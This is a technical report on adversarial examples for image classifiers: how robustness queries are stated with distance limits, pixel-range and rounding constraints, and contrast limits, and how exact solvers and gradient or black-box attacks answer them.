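# Searching for Small Adversarial Changes to Images by Query: Distance Limits, Pixel Constraints and Gradient Attacks

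## What the search looks for

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "deer" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps in sequence using constants, called weights, that are learned from labelled images. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier labels differently from a correctly classified image, even though the two are so close that they show the same thing. The seed image is the correctly classified image around which the search takes place. Given a limit on how far the pixels may move from the seed, the aim is to find out whether any image within that limit gets a different label.

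In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered such images for deep networks and coined the name. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year, and traces similar tricks against spam filters to 2004. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that deep networks are still vulnerable.

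### From pixel values to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, one grey level per pixel. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard collection, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. In this report, "pixel value" means one of these numbers, so a colour pixel has three.

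The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The label is the class with the highest logit.

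Many classifiers add a final step, the softmax, which turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and −1 into roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which people usually read as probabilities. It never changes the order of the classes, so the label is the same whether one takes it from the logits or the probabilities.

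The label alone doesn't show how close an image is to being classified differently. An image with logits of 2.0 for "deer" and 1.9 for "truck" gets the label "deer", and so does an image with logits of 2.0 and −5.0, but the first is much closer to changing label. An attacker who can see the logits can tell whether a small change to the pixels helped, even when the label stays the same.

### Distance, and the box around the seed

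"Close" needs a number. The usual choices are norms, which are rules for turning a list of pixel changes into a single size. The infinity norm takes the largest change to any one pixel value and ignores the rest. The Euclidean norm squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, as one does for straight-line distance. Take a three-pixel seed with values (100, 150, 200):

| Changed image | Change per pixel | Infinity norm | Euclidean norm |
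|---|---|---|---|
| (104, 147, 200) | 4, −3, 0 | 4 | √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5 |
| (104, 154, 204) | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | √(16 + 16 + 16) ≈ 6.9 |
| (106, 150, 200) | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | √(36 + 0 + 0) = 6 |

Which image is nearer depends on the norm. Moving one pixel by 6 is a smaller change than moving all three by 4 under the Euclidean norm, but a larger one under the infinity norm. The gap between the two norms grows with the size of the image. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 4 gives a Euclidean norm of about 222, while the infinity norm is still 4.

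In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) interpret the infinity norm as setting the same maximum change for every pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. They also warn that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, and they decline to pick a best one. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model that withstands small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. A result under the infinity norm therefore does not carry over to other distance measures.

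The radius, written ε, is the largest infinity-norm distance that the search allows. With ε = 4, the first pixel of the three-pixel seed above can range from 96 to 104, the second from 146 to 154, and the third from 196 to 204. Mathematicians call the set of points within a given distance of a centre a ball, whatever its shape, and under the infinity norm the ball is a box with one interval per pixel value. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) describes it as an n-dimensional cube. Each pixel's limit in the box is independent of the other pixels, whereas in the Euclidean ball, which is round, it depends on how far the others have moved. This independence makes it easy to check whether an image is inside the box and to bring it back if it is outside.

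The box is simple to describe but can hold an enormous number of images. If pixel values are whole numbers, the three-pixel box holds 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 images, few enough for a computer to try them all. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with the same radius, the box holds 9^3,072 images, a number with 2,932 digits.

An adversarial example must still show what the seed shows, but measuring distance doesn't check this. Keeping the radius small is a substitute for that check, and it fails when the radius is large. At ε = 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, the box around every possible seed contains the same flat grey picture. That picture has no right label, so a classifier that labels it differently from the seed has not shown a flaw.

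### One image, or every image

Written out, with $x$ for the seed and $x'$ for a candidate, the search asks whether

$$\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and } \text{label}(x') \ne \text{label}(x).$$

A "yes" needs only one image, which anyone can check by running it through the classifier and looking at the label. A "no" means that every image in the box gets the seed's label, a property researchers call local robustness. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) negate the robustness claim and have a solver look for an image that satisfies the negation. Any such image is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none can exist, the network is locally robust at that seed for that radius.

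The question above is untargeted: any wrong label will do. A targeted version requires a particular wrong label, such as "truck". With ten classes, the untargeted question is equivalent to nine targeted ones joined by "or", so its answer is "no" only if all nine answers are "no".

Trying many random images from the box is an unreliable way to find out whether it contains a misclassified one. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until they were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The misclassified images sit in small pockets that random sampling seldom hits, so a thousand failed tries are very weak evidence that the box has no such pocket.

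If the nearest differently labelled image lies at distance $d$ from the seed, the answer is "no" for every radius below $d$ and "yes" from $d$ upwards. Katz and colleagues observe that a solver can therefore approximate $d$ by binary search. An ordinary attack gives only an upper bound on $d$, the distance to the image it finds, because a better attack might find a closer one.

A proof of local robustness covers only one seed. Katz and colleagues list as a drawback that the property does not necessarily carry over to inputs that haven't been checked. A low value of $d$ is not always a fault, because a seed that really is near the border between two classes may have a neighbour that rightly gets a different label.

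A real search has limited time, so it can end in three ways. The result is "satisfiable" if the search finds an image that meets the conditions, "unsatisfiable" if it proves that no such image exists, and "unknown" if it stops before establishing either. The conditions describe a failure of the classifier, so "satisfiable" is a bad result for the person who built it.

The scoring in the yearly competition for programs that answer such questions shows how much the field values distinguishing these outcomes. In the 2025 round, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, running out of time earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. When two programs disagreed, the one reporting a counterexample had to produce an image that worked.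 This rule is sensible because one evaluation of the network confirms a counterexample, whereas a written-out proof that none exists can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*.

"Unknown" is the outcome that reports most easily omit. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, took ten small networks trained on MNIST and gave an exact solver, which can prove that no adversarial example exists, up to five minutes for each of 100 images per network. On average it proved local robustness for 81.6 of the 100 images at a radius of 0.006, for 54.3 at 0.007 and for 22.3 at 0.008. An image missing from those counts may have an adversarial example in its box, or the solver may have run out of time. Each proof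 applies only to the set of weights the solver checked, and the counts varied widely between networks. At 0.007 the standard deviation was 28.9 points, even though the networks differed only in the random numbers used in training and had almost identical accuracy.

Gradient-based attacks, which follow the direction that moves the scores towards a wrong label, either find an image or fail, and cannot return "unsatisfiable". If an attack fails on most seeds, the network may be strong or the attack may be weak, and Scionis and colleagues stress that the resulting robustness figure looks the same in both cases.

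### Two meanings of "query", and what the searcher can see

The literature uses the word "query" for two quite different things. One is a declarative question about a network, as in *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), where the user states conditions on the input and the output, and the system looks for an input that meets them. The paper describes generating adversarial examples as "a fixed query on the network". Elboher and colleagues use the word similarly, for a network combined with a set of allowed inputs and a set of outputs to look for.

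In work on attacking online services, a query is a single use of the model: send one image, get one answer. The number of queries matters there because services charge for them. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 or more per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack needing a million of them would have cost about $2,400. Calling a single run of the classifier a "model call" lets "query" keep its declarative sense. Answering one query may take thousands of model calls.

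Even when "query" means a call to the model, papers count queries differently, so published counts need some care. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a search method that uses only logits, counts each forward pass, or run from pixels to logits. Scionis and colleagues also count each backward pass, which computes a gradient, so an attack step with one forward pass and one backward pass counts as two queries.

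How many calls a search needs depends heavily on what information the attacker has. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For the searches described here, the useful part of that knowledge is the weights, which let the attacker compute exactly how each logit responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system's internals, and often just sends images and reads the output. The attack is called score-based if the output includes scores and decision-based if it is only the label.

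Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more calls an attack needs when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, a network for ordinary photographs, at a radius of 0.05 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The median attack took 11,550 calls with the probabilities of all classes visible, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. The last figure comes from 100 images, and the others come from 1,000. Methods have improved a great deal since, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need under 1,000 calls. Researchers are still working on the label-only setting. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees one label per call, has a fixed budget of calls, and gets at least one correctly classified image of the target class as a guide.

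A black-box search can prove that the box contains no adversarial image only by trying every image in it, because each call gives the label of just one image. To establish "unsatisfiable" without trying them all, a solver has to work from the weights, which let it bound the logits for the whole box at once.

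## Writing the query: seed, label, distance and radius

DL2, the system by Fischer and colleagues that looks for inputs meeting a user's conditions, has a query language modelled on SQL, the standard language for databases. One of the paper's sample queries asks for an image that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels "truck" although it lies close to a photograph of a deer. It has five lines:

| Line | What it requires |
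|---|---|
| `find i[32, 32, 3]` | An unknown image `i` of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each |
| `where i in [0, 255],` | All 3,072 values lie between 0 and 255 |
| `class(NN(i)) = 9,` | The classifier `NN` gives `i` the label 9, which is "truck" |
| `‖i - deer‖∞ < 25,` | No value differs from the deer's by 25 or more |
| `‖i - deer‖∞ > 5` | At least one value differs from the deer's by more than 5 |

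The commas mean "and". The names `deer` and `NN` stand for the seed image and the network, which the user defines outside the query. The query does not require the network to label the seed "deer", so the user has to check that first. If the network mislabelled the seed, the seed itself would satisfy an untargeted query at every radius, and the "adversarial example" would be an ordinary error.

Two optional lines can follow. `init` sets the image where the search starts, and `return` specifies an output other than `i`. The deer query has neither, but all seven of the paper's templates for adversarial examples use `init` to start from the seed. DL2 searches by turning the conditions into a loss and minimising it, which doesn't affect what the query means.

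### What "the label is truck" means

Writing $z_0, \dots, z_9$ for the ten logits, with deer as class 4 and truck as class 9, the label is "truck" when

$$z_9 > z_0 \ \text{ and } \ z_9 > z_1 \ \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } \ z_9 > z_8.$$

All nine inequalities must hold. Fischer and colleagues define `class` in terms of probabilities. To avoid numerical problems, they compute it from logits, which give the same label.

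To find an image labelled "truck", the query needs to compare the truck logit with the logit of every other class, not only deer. An image with logits of 2.0 for deer, 2.1 for truck and 3.0 for horse has a higher logit for truck than for deer, but its label is "horse".

For an untargeted query, though, such an image is good enough. The image stops being a "deer" as soon as any class overtakes deer, whichever class ends up on top. The untargeted condition therefore compares deer with each of the other nine classes and joins the comparisons with "or", which logicians call a disjunction:

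$$z_0 \ge z_4 \ \text{ or } \ z_1 \ge z_4 \ \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } \ z_9 \ge z_4.$$

A solver can check the disjunction whole or in pieces. The tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* uses Vehicle, a language for writing such conditions, and splits the disjunction into pieces. For each MNIST digit, the tool runs nine solver queries, one for each wrong digit.

The tutorial gives an image a label only if that label's score is strictly higher than every other score, so the disjunction uses ≥ and a tie counts as a failure of robustness. The truck condition uses >, so a tie between truck and another class doesn't count as "truck". Exact ties hardly ever matter in a large network, but a query still has to define how to treat them.

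A query can also require the network to be confident in its mistake, and several DL2 templates require a probability above 0.8 for the wrong label. This requirement can leave a query with no answer. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network that labels a photograph "horse" with 85.64% confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 can turn the label into "deer", but with only 24.13% confidence. No mislabelled image within that limit reaches 80% confidence, so a query with the 0.8 threshold has no answer there, although the same query without it does.

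Softmax contains exponentials, but most exact solvers accept only linear conditions, meaning sums of variables multiplied by constants. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace "confidence below 80%" with the condition that the winning class's logit leads its closest rival's by less than ln 4, about 1.39. A lead that small guarantees a confidence below 80%, but the confidence can also be below 80% when the lead is larger. With ten classes, their error bound is a confidence as low as 31%, reached when all nine rivals score equally. Anyone using this condition should compute the real confidence of any image the solver finds.

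### A box with a hole in it

The upper limit gives the usual box, so where the deer image has the value 120, the new image must have a value strictly between 95 and 145. Whole-number pixel values can therefore change by at most 24.

The lower limit is awkward because it requires at least one of the 3,072 values to have changed by more than 5, up or down, which is an "or" with 6,144 alternatives. Geometrically, it removes a smaller box from the middle of the large one.

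The remaining region is not convex. A convex region, such as a box, contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Adding 10 to every value of the deer image, or subtracting 10 from every value, gives an image that satisfies both distance limits (supposing that no value leaves the range from 0 to 255). But the point halfway between these two images is the original deer image, at distance 0, which the lower limit forbids. Search methods that step through the region and move points back when they leave it are much simpler when the region is convex, and an exact solver has to handle the extra "or" that the lower limit introduces.

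The lower limit has no obvious use for finding adversarial examples. It excludes an image classified as "truck" at distance 3 from the deer, which would be a more striking failure than one at distance 20. The limit also weakens a negative answer, because the solver would not have searched the inner box. Even if the query were unsatisfiable, the deer might still have an adversarial example well within distance 25. A query meant to test local robustness should have only the upper limit.

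### Which scale the radius is on

Interpreting a radius requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit of 25 becomes 25/255, or about 0.098, and the limit of 5 becomes about 0.020.

The deer query shows how easily the scales get mixed up. Its pixels range from 0 to 255, but the paper's list of networks gives both CIFAR-10 classifiers inputs between 0 and 1. The query is fine if `NN` stands for a wrapper that divides by 255 first. Without a wrapper, and with the deer image stored on the 0-to-1 scale, two real images can differ by at most 1, so requiring a distance above 5 excludes all of them. The range condition also allows values up to 255, which are far outside the network's input range.

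Published queries use both the 0-to-255 and 0-to-1 pixel scales. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), which concerns traffic signs, includes a file that requires the last pixel value to lie between 14 and 34. This is consistent with a seed value of 24 and a radius of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The Vehicle tutorial uses a radius of 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale.

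| Query | Radius, 0 to 255 | Radius, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deer and truck, Fischer and colleagues | 25 | 0.098 |
| Horse and deer, Afzal and colleagues | 16 | 0.063 |
| Traffic signs, *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* | 10 | 0.039 |
| Digits, Vehicle | 1.275 | 0.005 |

The largest of these radii is almost twenty times the smallest, so "robust" in one row is a far weaker statement than in another.

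The word "normalised" is also ambiguous. *FocusBranch* (2026), which deals with changes to a few pixels, uses it for images with values between 0 and 1. Many practitioners use it for a second step, subtracting an average from each value and dividing by a standard deviation, often a different one for each colour. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for red and 0.20 for blue, a radius of 0.098 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.392 for red and 0.49 for blue. Someone who applies 0.098 directly to the converted values searches a box only a quarter as wide as intended in red and a fifth as wide in blue, and may well report that no adversarial example exists when the intended box contains one.

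The simplest remedy is to make the conversion the network's first layer and write the query in ordinary pixel values. Exact solvers can handle this layer because it only subtracts a constant and divides by another, the same kind of arithmetic that every other layer does.

### The same question in VNN-LIB

Exact solvers mostly use another notation, VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a pair of files. One holds the trained network in ONNX, a common exchange format. The other lists conditions in the style of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. The operator comes first in this style, so `(< a b)` means that a is less than b.

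The deer query below uses version 2.0 of the format. Daggitt (2025) announced this version in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The query assumes that the deer's first pixel value is 120. The dots stand for repetitions that appear in full in a real file, which also starts with a version line.

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X real [32,32,3])
  (declare-output Y real [10]))

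; upper limit: each value stays within 25 of the deer's
(assert (> X[0,0,0] 95.0))
(assert (< X[0,0,0] 145.0))
...
; lower limit: some value moves by more than 5
(assert (or (< X[0,0,0] 115.0) (> X[0,0,0] 125.0) ...))

; truck beats every other class
(assert (and (> Y[9] Y[0]) (> Y[9] Y[1]) ... (> Y[9] Y[8])))
```

Where a pixel value in the deer image is near 0 or 255, the bounds stop at the end of the pixel range. An untargeted query replaces the last condition with `(or (>= Y[0] Y[4]) (>= Y[1] Y[4]) ...)`, with one comparison for each class except deer. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) states that the word `real` permits the solver to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, even though the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

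*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) states that a specification defines a counterexample, and that a solver proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable. To prove that the network still classifies a deer image as a deer after any allowed change, the file must therefore describe a changed image for which deer does not have the highest logit. It is easy to write the opposite condition by mistake. If the file specified that deer has the highest logit, the solver would answer "satisfiable" and could return the unchanged seed, which would not show whether a counterexample exists.

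In 2023 Demarchi and colleagues described a VNN-LIB property as a statement that every input within the bounds gives an output in a safe zone. The competition's files instead contain the negation, that some input within the bounds gives an output outside the safe zone. VNN-LIB 2.0 resolves this inconsistency by formally defining a query as the question of whether some input makes all the assertions true at once.

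Version 1.0 also lacked a formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers had come to accept incompatible variants of it. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition already came with a version 2.0 file, although solvers went back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they didn't support.

A solver may accept a condition but still handle it badly. Afzal and colleagues warn that most leading solvers work best when the condition on the output consists of linear comparisons joined only by "and" or only by "or". The targeted and untargeted conditions both have that form, which is a good reason to leave out further requirements unless the question needs them.

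### The query as a logical formula

Both notations express the same logical sentence. Write $a$ for the seed, $x$ for the unknown image and $F_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$. Without the lower limit, and with the report's usual "at most ε" for the radius, the truck query reads

$$\exists x \; \Big( \bigwedge_j |x_j - a_j| \le \varepsilon \;\; \wedge \;\; \bigwedge_{k \ne 9} F_9(x) > F_k(x) \Big),$$

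where ∃ means "there exists" and the large wedges mean that every condition in the list holds. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, study formulas of this kind. Their language is first-order logic over the real numbers: variables stand for real numbers, and formulas combine addition, multiplication and comparison with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A function symbol stands for the network, which the formula can consult only through its inputs and outputs.

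An important fragment of this language is linear arithmetic, in which a formula can multiply variables only by constants. The infinity norm fits in this fragment because $|x_j - a_j| \le \varepsilon$ is a pair of linear inequalities. The Euclidean norm squares the changes, so it does not fit. A ReLU network fits because each ReLU with input $z$ and output $r$ satisfies one of two linear cases, either $z \ge 0$ and $r = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $r = 0$. With the infinity norm, the whole query therefore needs only linear arithmetic and many uses of "or".

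An algorithm exists that always answers such formulas correctly, so in principle no query has to end in "unknown". Grohe and colleagues add that, for a fixed query, the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the network's description, provided the description is a formula with no "for all" or "there exists".

That proviso matters because the running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and a query about a CIFAR-10 image has at least 3,072. Deep networks add another difficulty, because their functions can have exponentially many linear pieces and a formula of the required kind has to cover them all. A follow-up paper, *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026), proves that depth alone is enough to make a query hard. When the number of layers is not fixed, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network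 with one input and one output ever gives a value other than zero. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The proof encodes the true-or-false choices of such a problem in the binary digits of the single input.

The 2024 paper calls its logic a "declarative benchmark" of what a language can express, and the follow-up calls it a yardstick. The logic is useful for comparing languages. For instance, the 2024 paper shows that if the number of layers is fixed, an SQL-like language working on a table of the network's weights can express every query in the linear fragment, including queries for adversarial examples under the infinity norm. This result is only about which queries can be written, so it gives no reason to expect a database to answer the deer query in reasonable time.

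### A classifier with two pixels

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. It takes two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and has two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The network has two classes. Class A always scores 0.25, and class B scores $h_1 + h_2$. At the seed, (0.4, 0.5), both ReLU units receive −0.1 and output 0, so B scores 0 and the label is A.

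With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted queries coincide. For a radius ε, the query asks for values that satisfy

$$|x_1 - 0.4| \le \varepsilon, \quad |x_2 - 0.5| \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1, \quad h_1 + h_2 > 0.25.$$

A few images from the neighbourhood of the seed:

| Image | Distance from seed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
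| (0.55, 0.65) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | B |

The last row shows that the query is satisfiable at radius 0.2. The middle row doesn't show whether it is satisfiable at radius 0.15, because the row covers only one of infinitely many images. The query is in fact unsatisfiable at that radius, since no image within 0.15 of the seed gets the label B.

The threshold between the two outcomes is 0.175. At that radius, B can reach at most 0.25, which only ties with A. The query above is therefore unsatisfiable at 0.175 because it uses >, but it would be satisfiable with ≥.

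## Limiting pixel values and contrast

The radius alone doesn't keep pixel values within the range an image file can store, and it allows both scattered bright dots and a slight brightening of the whole picture. Users who want to rule out invalid values or certain patterns of change add conditions to the query. Most exact solvers need linear conditions, so they can use an added condition only if it can be written in that form.

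### The pixel range

If a seed value is 250 on the 0-to-255 scale and the radius is 25, the box allows 275, which no ordinary image file can hold. The pixel-range constraint excludes such results by requiring $0 \le x_j \le 255$ for every pixel value $x_j$. This adds two linear inequalities per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Combined with the radius, they give

$$\max(0,\; a_j - \varepsilon) \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; \min(255,\; a_j + \varepsilon),$$

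where $a_j$ is the seed's value. Both ends are constants, so the allowed region is still a box, and the value of 250 can now range from 225 to 255. The constraint matters most for images like MNIST digits, which have a large black background. A background pixel at 0 can only get lighter.

Clipping pixel values after the search can't replace limiting them during it, because the classifier may give the clipped image the seed's label again. One query by Fischer and colleagues includes the clipping. DL2 searches for a change to an MNIST image of a nine, and the query clips every value of the changed image to between 0 and 1 before passing it to the classifier. Clipping isn't linear, but it can be written exactly with two ReLUs, as $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(t-1)$, so a solver for ReLU networks can treat it as one more layer.

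In DL2's query templates, "pix con" stands for "pixel constraints", which Fischer and colleagues define as a box that keeps pixels in the proper input range. Despite the abbreviation, it does not limit contrast. A checkerboard of 0s and 255s, which has the highest contrast possible, satisfies it, and so does a flat grey picture. Two of the templates for adversarial examples differ only in whether they include this constraint, and DL2 solved all 50 instances of each.

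The thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) points out that noise at a single pixel can still be visible when pixel values are limited only to the image's full range.

### Whole-number levels

A solver can also return a fractional pixel value such as 131.37. An ordinary image file stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the image changes this value to 131. The classifier mislabeled the unrounded image but may label the saved one correctly.

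In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) studied how often an adversarial image stops fooling the classifier when its pixel values are converted to whole levels. Of the 35 published search methods whose descriptions they examined, 34 work on real-valued images and 29 make no allowance for rounding. They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings, converted each result to whole levels, and counted how many images still fooled the classifier. For ImageNet they used 100 photographs, each from a different class. Fourteen tools lost at least some of their successes, and eight lost more than half.

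| Tool | Type | Success before conversion | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Gradient-based attack | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | Gradient-based attack | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | Score-based black-box attack | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | Gradient-based attack | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean norm | Gradient-based attack | 100% | 10% |
| Planet | Exact solver | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | Exact solver | 42% | 0% |

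The attacks in the table were run on ImageNet and the two solvers on MNIST. Bu and colleagues warn that the settings differed too much to rank the tools fairly. The drop within each row is still informative, and it is much larger than Carlini and Wagner expected when they wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade the quality" of an adversarial example.

The losses are large because many tools look for the smallest change that works. The resulting image lies barely across the border between two classes, and many of its values may have changed by less than half a level, which rounding undoes. BIM changes values in whole levels, so it loses no successes to rounding. Another toolkit's version of BIM adds a binary search that moves the finished image back towards the seed until it is close to the border. With that step on, BIM lost 90% of its successes in conversion.

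The two-pixel classifier shows the same effect on a coarse grid. Suppose an image file can store only the pixel values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. At radius 0.18, the real-valued query has the solution (0.58, 0.68), where class B scores 0.26 and class A scores 0.25. Rounding to the nearest stored values gives (0.6, 0.7), which is outside the radius. Rounding towards the seed gives (0.5, 0.6), where B scores only 0.1. The classifier assigns class A to all nine storable images in the box.

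The condition that excludes the false solution is

$$x_j = \frac{k_j}{255}, \qquad k_j \in \{0, 1, \dots, 255\}.$$

The equation is linear, but the requirement that $k_j$ be a whole number is not, because the allowed values have gaps between them. Mixed-integer solvers, which accept whole-number variables, can handle it but need one such variable per pixel value. Bu and colleagues note that solvers such as Planet and MIPVerify are complete only for real-valued images. When the images are stored ones, these solvers can report counterexamples that don't exist among them. An "unsatisfiable" result still holds for stored images, since the real-valued images that the solver has ruled out include every stored image in the box.

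Some simpler precautions help. A radius of 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 levels, but stored images use only whole levels. When Bu and colleagues replaced it with 76/255 in FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, the loss fell from 0.03% to zero. Requiring more confidence in the wrong label helped the Carlini and Wagner attack but not the black-box attack ZOO. Carlini and Wagner's repair, a greedy search that changes one stored value at a time, preserved many more of their adversarial images without making the changes larger. Ten of the 14 affected tools had no setting that reduced the problem.

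### Limits on neighbouring pixels

Contrast is about differences between pixel values, so a condition on it has to link pixels that the box treats separately. Write $d_j = x_j - a_j$ for the change at pixel $j$. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, suggest limiting how much the change can vary between neighbours:

$$|d_i - d_j| < \tau \quad \text{for all adjacent pixels } i \text{ and } j.$$

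They use the same symbol for this limit and the per-pixel limit, but the two values can differ, so this report uses $\tau$ to distinguish them. Each pair of adjacent pixels requires two linear inequalities. An MNIST digit has 1,512 horizontal and vertical pairs, so the whole condition requires 3,024 inequalities.

With $\tau = 5$ on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel's value can rise by 25 only if the pixels around it rise too, so that the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by less than 5. Adding 25 to every pixel satisfies this condition because all the changes are equal.

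A simpler version limits contrast in the new image itself by requiring $|x_i - x_j| \le \tau$. This constraint is also linear, but few real images satisfy it. A seed with a white stroke next to a black background violates it, for example, and a small box around that seed may contain no permitted image. The solver would then report "unsatisfiable" regardless of the classifier.

Fischer and colleagues tested related linear conditions, which control the order of neighbouring changes but not the size of the steps. They found that adversarial examples can exist even when such conditions impose a rigid pattern on the whole change. Starting from an image of a nine, they used DL2 to search for altered images that the classifier would label as each of the other digits. When the change had to increase from left to right along all 28 rows, DL2 found an image for all nine target digits. It did so again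 with a top-to-bottom condition on all 28 columns. With both requirements at once, 1,512 conditions in total, it found an image for only one target, and the other eight searches ran out of time.

### Limits scaled to local variation

A smaller radius also removes conspicuous dots. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used an exact solver to minimise the total change needed to fool a small MNIST network, and changing two or three pixels was often enough. When they allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, the solver had to change more pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports the same pattern for attacks with a limit on the total change. When the change to each pixel was capped, these attacks kept much of their success and spread the changes over more of the image.

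A uniform cap on pixel changes ignores what the image shows. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, object that the cap has to be very small everywhere, because people notice almost any variation in an evenly coloured region such as the sky. The same change would go unnoticed in dense leaves, an effect vision researchers call contrast masking.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, built contrast masking into a distance. For each pixel they compute the standard deviation $SD_j$ of the seed's values in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. They then divide the size of each change by it and limit the sum:

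$$\sum_j \frac{|d_j|}{SD_j} \le D_{\max}.$$

The deviations come from the seed, so they are constants. Adding one variable per pixel makes the absolute values linear, as Fischetti and Jo do for their total change. A flat block has a deviation of zero, so any change there has an infinite penalty.

A limit on the sum doesn't separately limit how much any single pixel can change. Luo and colleagues set $D_{\max}$ to 70 in some of their experiments, and changing a pixel from black to white in a block with a deviation of 0.1 would add only 10 to the sum. Their reported results are also hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 their attack reached an average distance of 51.98, against 92.25 for an older attack called JSMA, but their attack was designed to keep this distance small. The examples they print do look cleaner than JSMA's, but testing whether people notice the changes requires human viewers.

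Croce and Hein give each pixel its own limit. They measure the standard deviation of a pixel and its two immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and take the square root of the smaller result:

$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\min\big(\sigma_j^{\text{horizontal}},\; \sigma_j^{\text{vertical}}\big)}.$$

In a grey image the new value must then satisfy

$$a_j - \kappa\sigma_j \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; a_j + \kappa\sigma_j,$$

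where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength. This is again a box, only with sides of different lengths, so it is as easy to use as the ordinary radius. Taking the smaller deviation protects straight edges. Along a vertical edge the values change from left to right but not from top to bottom, so $\sigma_j$ is zero and the pixel can't move.

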